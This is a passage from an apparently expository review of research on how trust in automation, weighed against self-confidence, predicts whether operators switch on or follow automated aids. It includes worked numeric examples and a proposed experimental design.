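Most of the 25 correlations concern people who agreed or disagreed with an aid that was always present. Only six concern switching automation on, and their simple average is 0.07. These six come from Muir and Moray's two experiments, Lee and Moray's first experiment and a study of automated parking in a Tesla, with 53 participants in all. That is far too little data to settle how trust affects the choice to switch automation on.

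A low correlation across people also doesn't mean that trust has no effect. In their own experiments, Pharmer and colleagues had people steer a simulated ship away from a collision, with advice from an aid that was right about 87 percent of the time. People who trusted the aid more were only slightly more likely to follow it. But in the second experiment, participants followed the aid less on harder problems, which the researchers attributed to the aid being less reliable on those problems and participants trusting it less as a result. Trust can therefore help explain why the same people depend on an aid less in one situation than in another, even if it does little to predict who depends on it most.

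### Why Lee and Moray's model explained so much more

Lee and Moray's time-series model (ARMAV) accounted for about 61 to 87 percent of the variance in the use of the plant's three controllers, whereas trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) accounted for about 10 percent in Patton's experiment. The two figures measure different things. Lee and Moray followed each operator from trial to trial, and their model also included the operator's previous use of the controllers and personal bias. Patton's correlation uses only the trust and self-confidence ratings, and mostly compares one person with another.

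Previous use alone can explain much of the variance in use, without any ratings of trust or self-confidence. If use on one trial correlates at 0.8 with use on the next, an equation containing only previous use will explain 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the variance, which is within Lee and Moray's range.

To see how both results could describe the same behavior, suppose that the variance in use on some plant breaks down as follows (the figures are invented, and the parts don't overlap):

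| Source of the variation in use | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences for manual or automatic control | 45% |
| Staying in the previous mode | 25% |
| T − SC | 10% |
| Everything else | 20% |

A model with the first three terms would explain 80 percent of the variance, and a model with only trust minus self-confidence (T − SC) would explain 10 percent, even though the beliefs would be equally important in both analyses.

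Another difference is that Lee and Moray introduced faults that made trust and self-confidence diverge during the experiment, whereas Patton's aid behaved the same way throughout, apart from the effect of the number of ships. Beliefs that change more have more chance to affect use. Comparing people also brings in differences in how they use a rating scale, which do not matter when a researcher compares one person's ratings over time.

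A fair comparison would measure how much T − SC adds to a model that already includes previous use and personal bias. Patton's participants chose on each trial whether to use the aid, so her data could support part of this analysis.

### Following the rule and choosing badly

The rule predicts what operators do, and it would be easy to read it as advice as well. But it leads to good decisions only if people's beliefs match the facts. Suppose an automatic controller makes the right decision 75 percent of the time, and two operators both rate their trust in it at 7 out of 10:

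| | Right by hand | Self-confidence | T − SC | Mode chosen under the rule | Right in that mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident operator | 60% | 8 | −1 | Manual | 60% |
| Underconfident operator | 85% | 6 | +1 | Automatic | 75% |

Both operators follow the rule, so T − SC predicts their choices perfectly, but both choose the worse mode. Over 100 decisions, the overconfident operator makes 15 more mistakes than the controller would have, and the underconfident one gets 10 wrong that he would have got right by hand.

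Such mistakes are likely to be common, because self-confidence is a poor guide to skill. In Patton's third experiment, the correlation between self-confidence and accuracy without the aid was 0.34 according to the results section and 0.20 according to the discussion. Suppose that skill and self-confidence both follow a bell curve, that the automation is exactly as good as the median person, and that everyone's trust in it equals the median self-confidence. People who follow the rule will then end up in the better mode about 56 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.20 and about 61 percent if it is 0.34, compared with 50 percent if they tossed a coin.

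Trust ratings also did not predict how much the US Army aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues used the automation. The aviators had something to gain by using it, since using it for 10 percent more of the time was associated with an improvement of about one point in the task score.

To help operators make better choices, designers have to improve the beliefs behind those choices. They could show operators a running record of how often manual and automatic control had each produced a good result. Researchers could also ask people to estimate both success rates as percentages instead of rating trust and self-confidence separately. Both answers would then be on the same scale, so a difference of zero would mean that the person expected equal results. Researchers could also compare both estimates with the true figures.

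### Do the beliefs cause the choice?

People may use automation because they trust it more than they trust themselves, or they may choose a mode for some other reason and then report beliefs that fit the choice. Patton's third experiment can't separate these possibilities, because participants again gave their ratings after choosing.

Asking for ratings first would help, as Colombatto and colleagues did with advice from GPT-4. But good results in automatic mode could still be a common cause of both the rating and later use. Several studies that Patton reviews find that trust statistically accounts for part of the link between an aid's reliability and people's dependence on it. These analyses have the same limitation, because nobody controlled the trust ratings directly.

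Stronger evidence comes from a 2021 study by Bowden and colleagues, cited by Patton, which changed how reliable people thought an aid was without changing its actual reliability. Trust and dependence both rose when people thought the aid was more reliable. This suggests that beliefs about automation affect what people do, but it doesn't show that the effect works through the attitude that a trust questionnaire measures.

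There is less evidence of this kind for self-confidence. In Patton's third experiment, the two groups started with different numbers of ships, which might have changed how confident they felt about the 15-ship task. But average self-confidence with 15 ships was almost the same in both groups (2.43 and 2.31), so the experiment could not show whether a change in self-confidence alone would change use of the automation.

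A direct test would randomly vary both trust in the aid and self-confidence while keeping the task and the aid the same. Before choosing whether to use the aid, half the participants would see examples of its best work and half would see typical examples. A separate random split would determine whether they saw examples of their own best work or their typical work. Researchers would ask some participants for ratings before the choice and ask the others for none, in case the questions themselves prompted people to compare the aid with themselves.

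The rule predicts that people who saw only the aid's best work should use it more, and people who saw only their own best work should use it less. If the examples raised trust and self-confidence by equal amounts, the two changes would cancel out for people who saw both, so they should use the aid as much as those who saw neither. If the ratings moved as intended but use stayed the same in all four groups, the ratings would accompany the choice without causing it.
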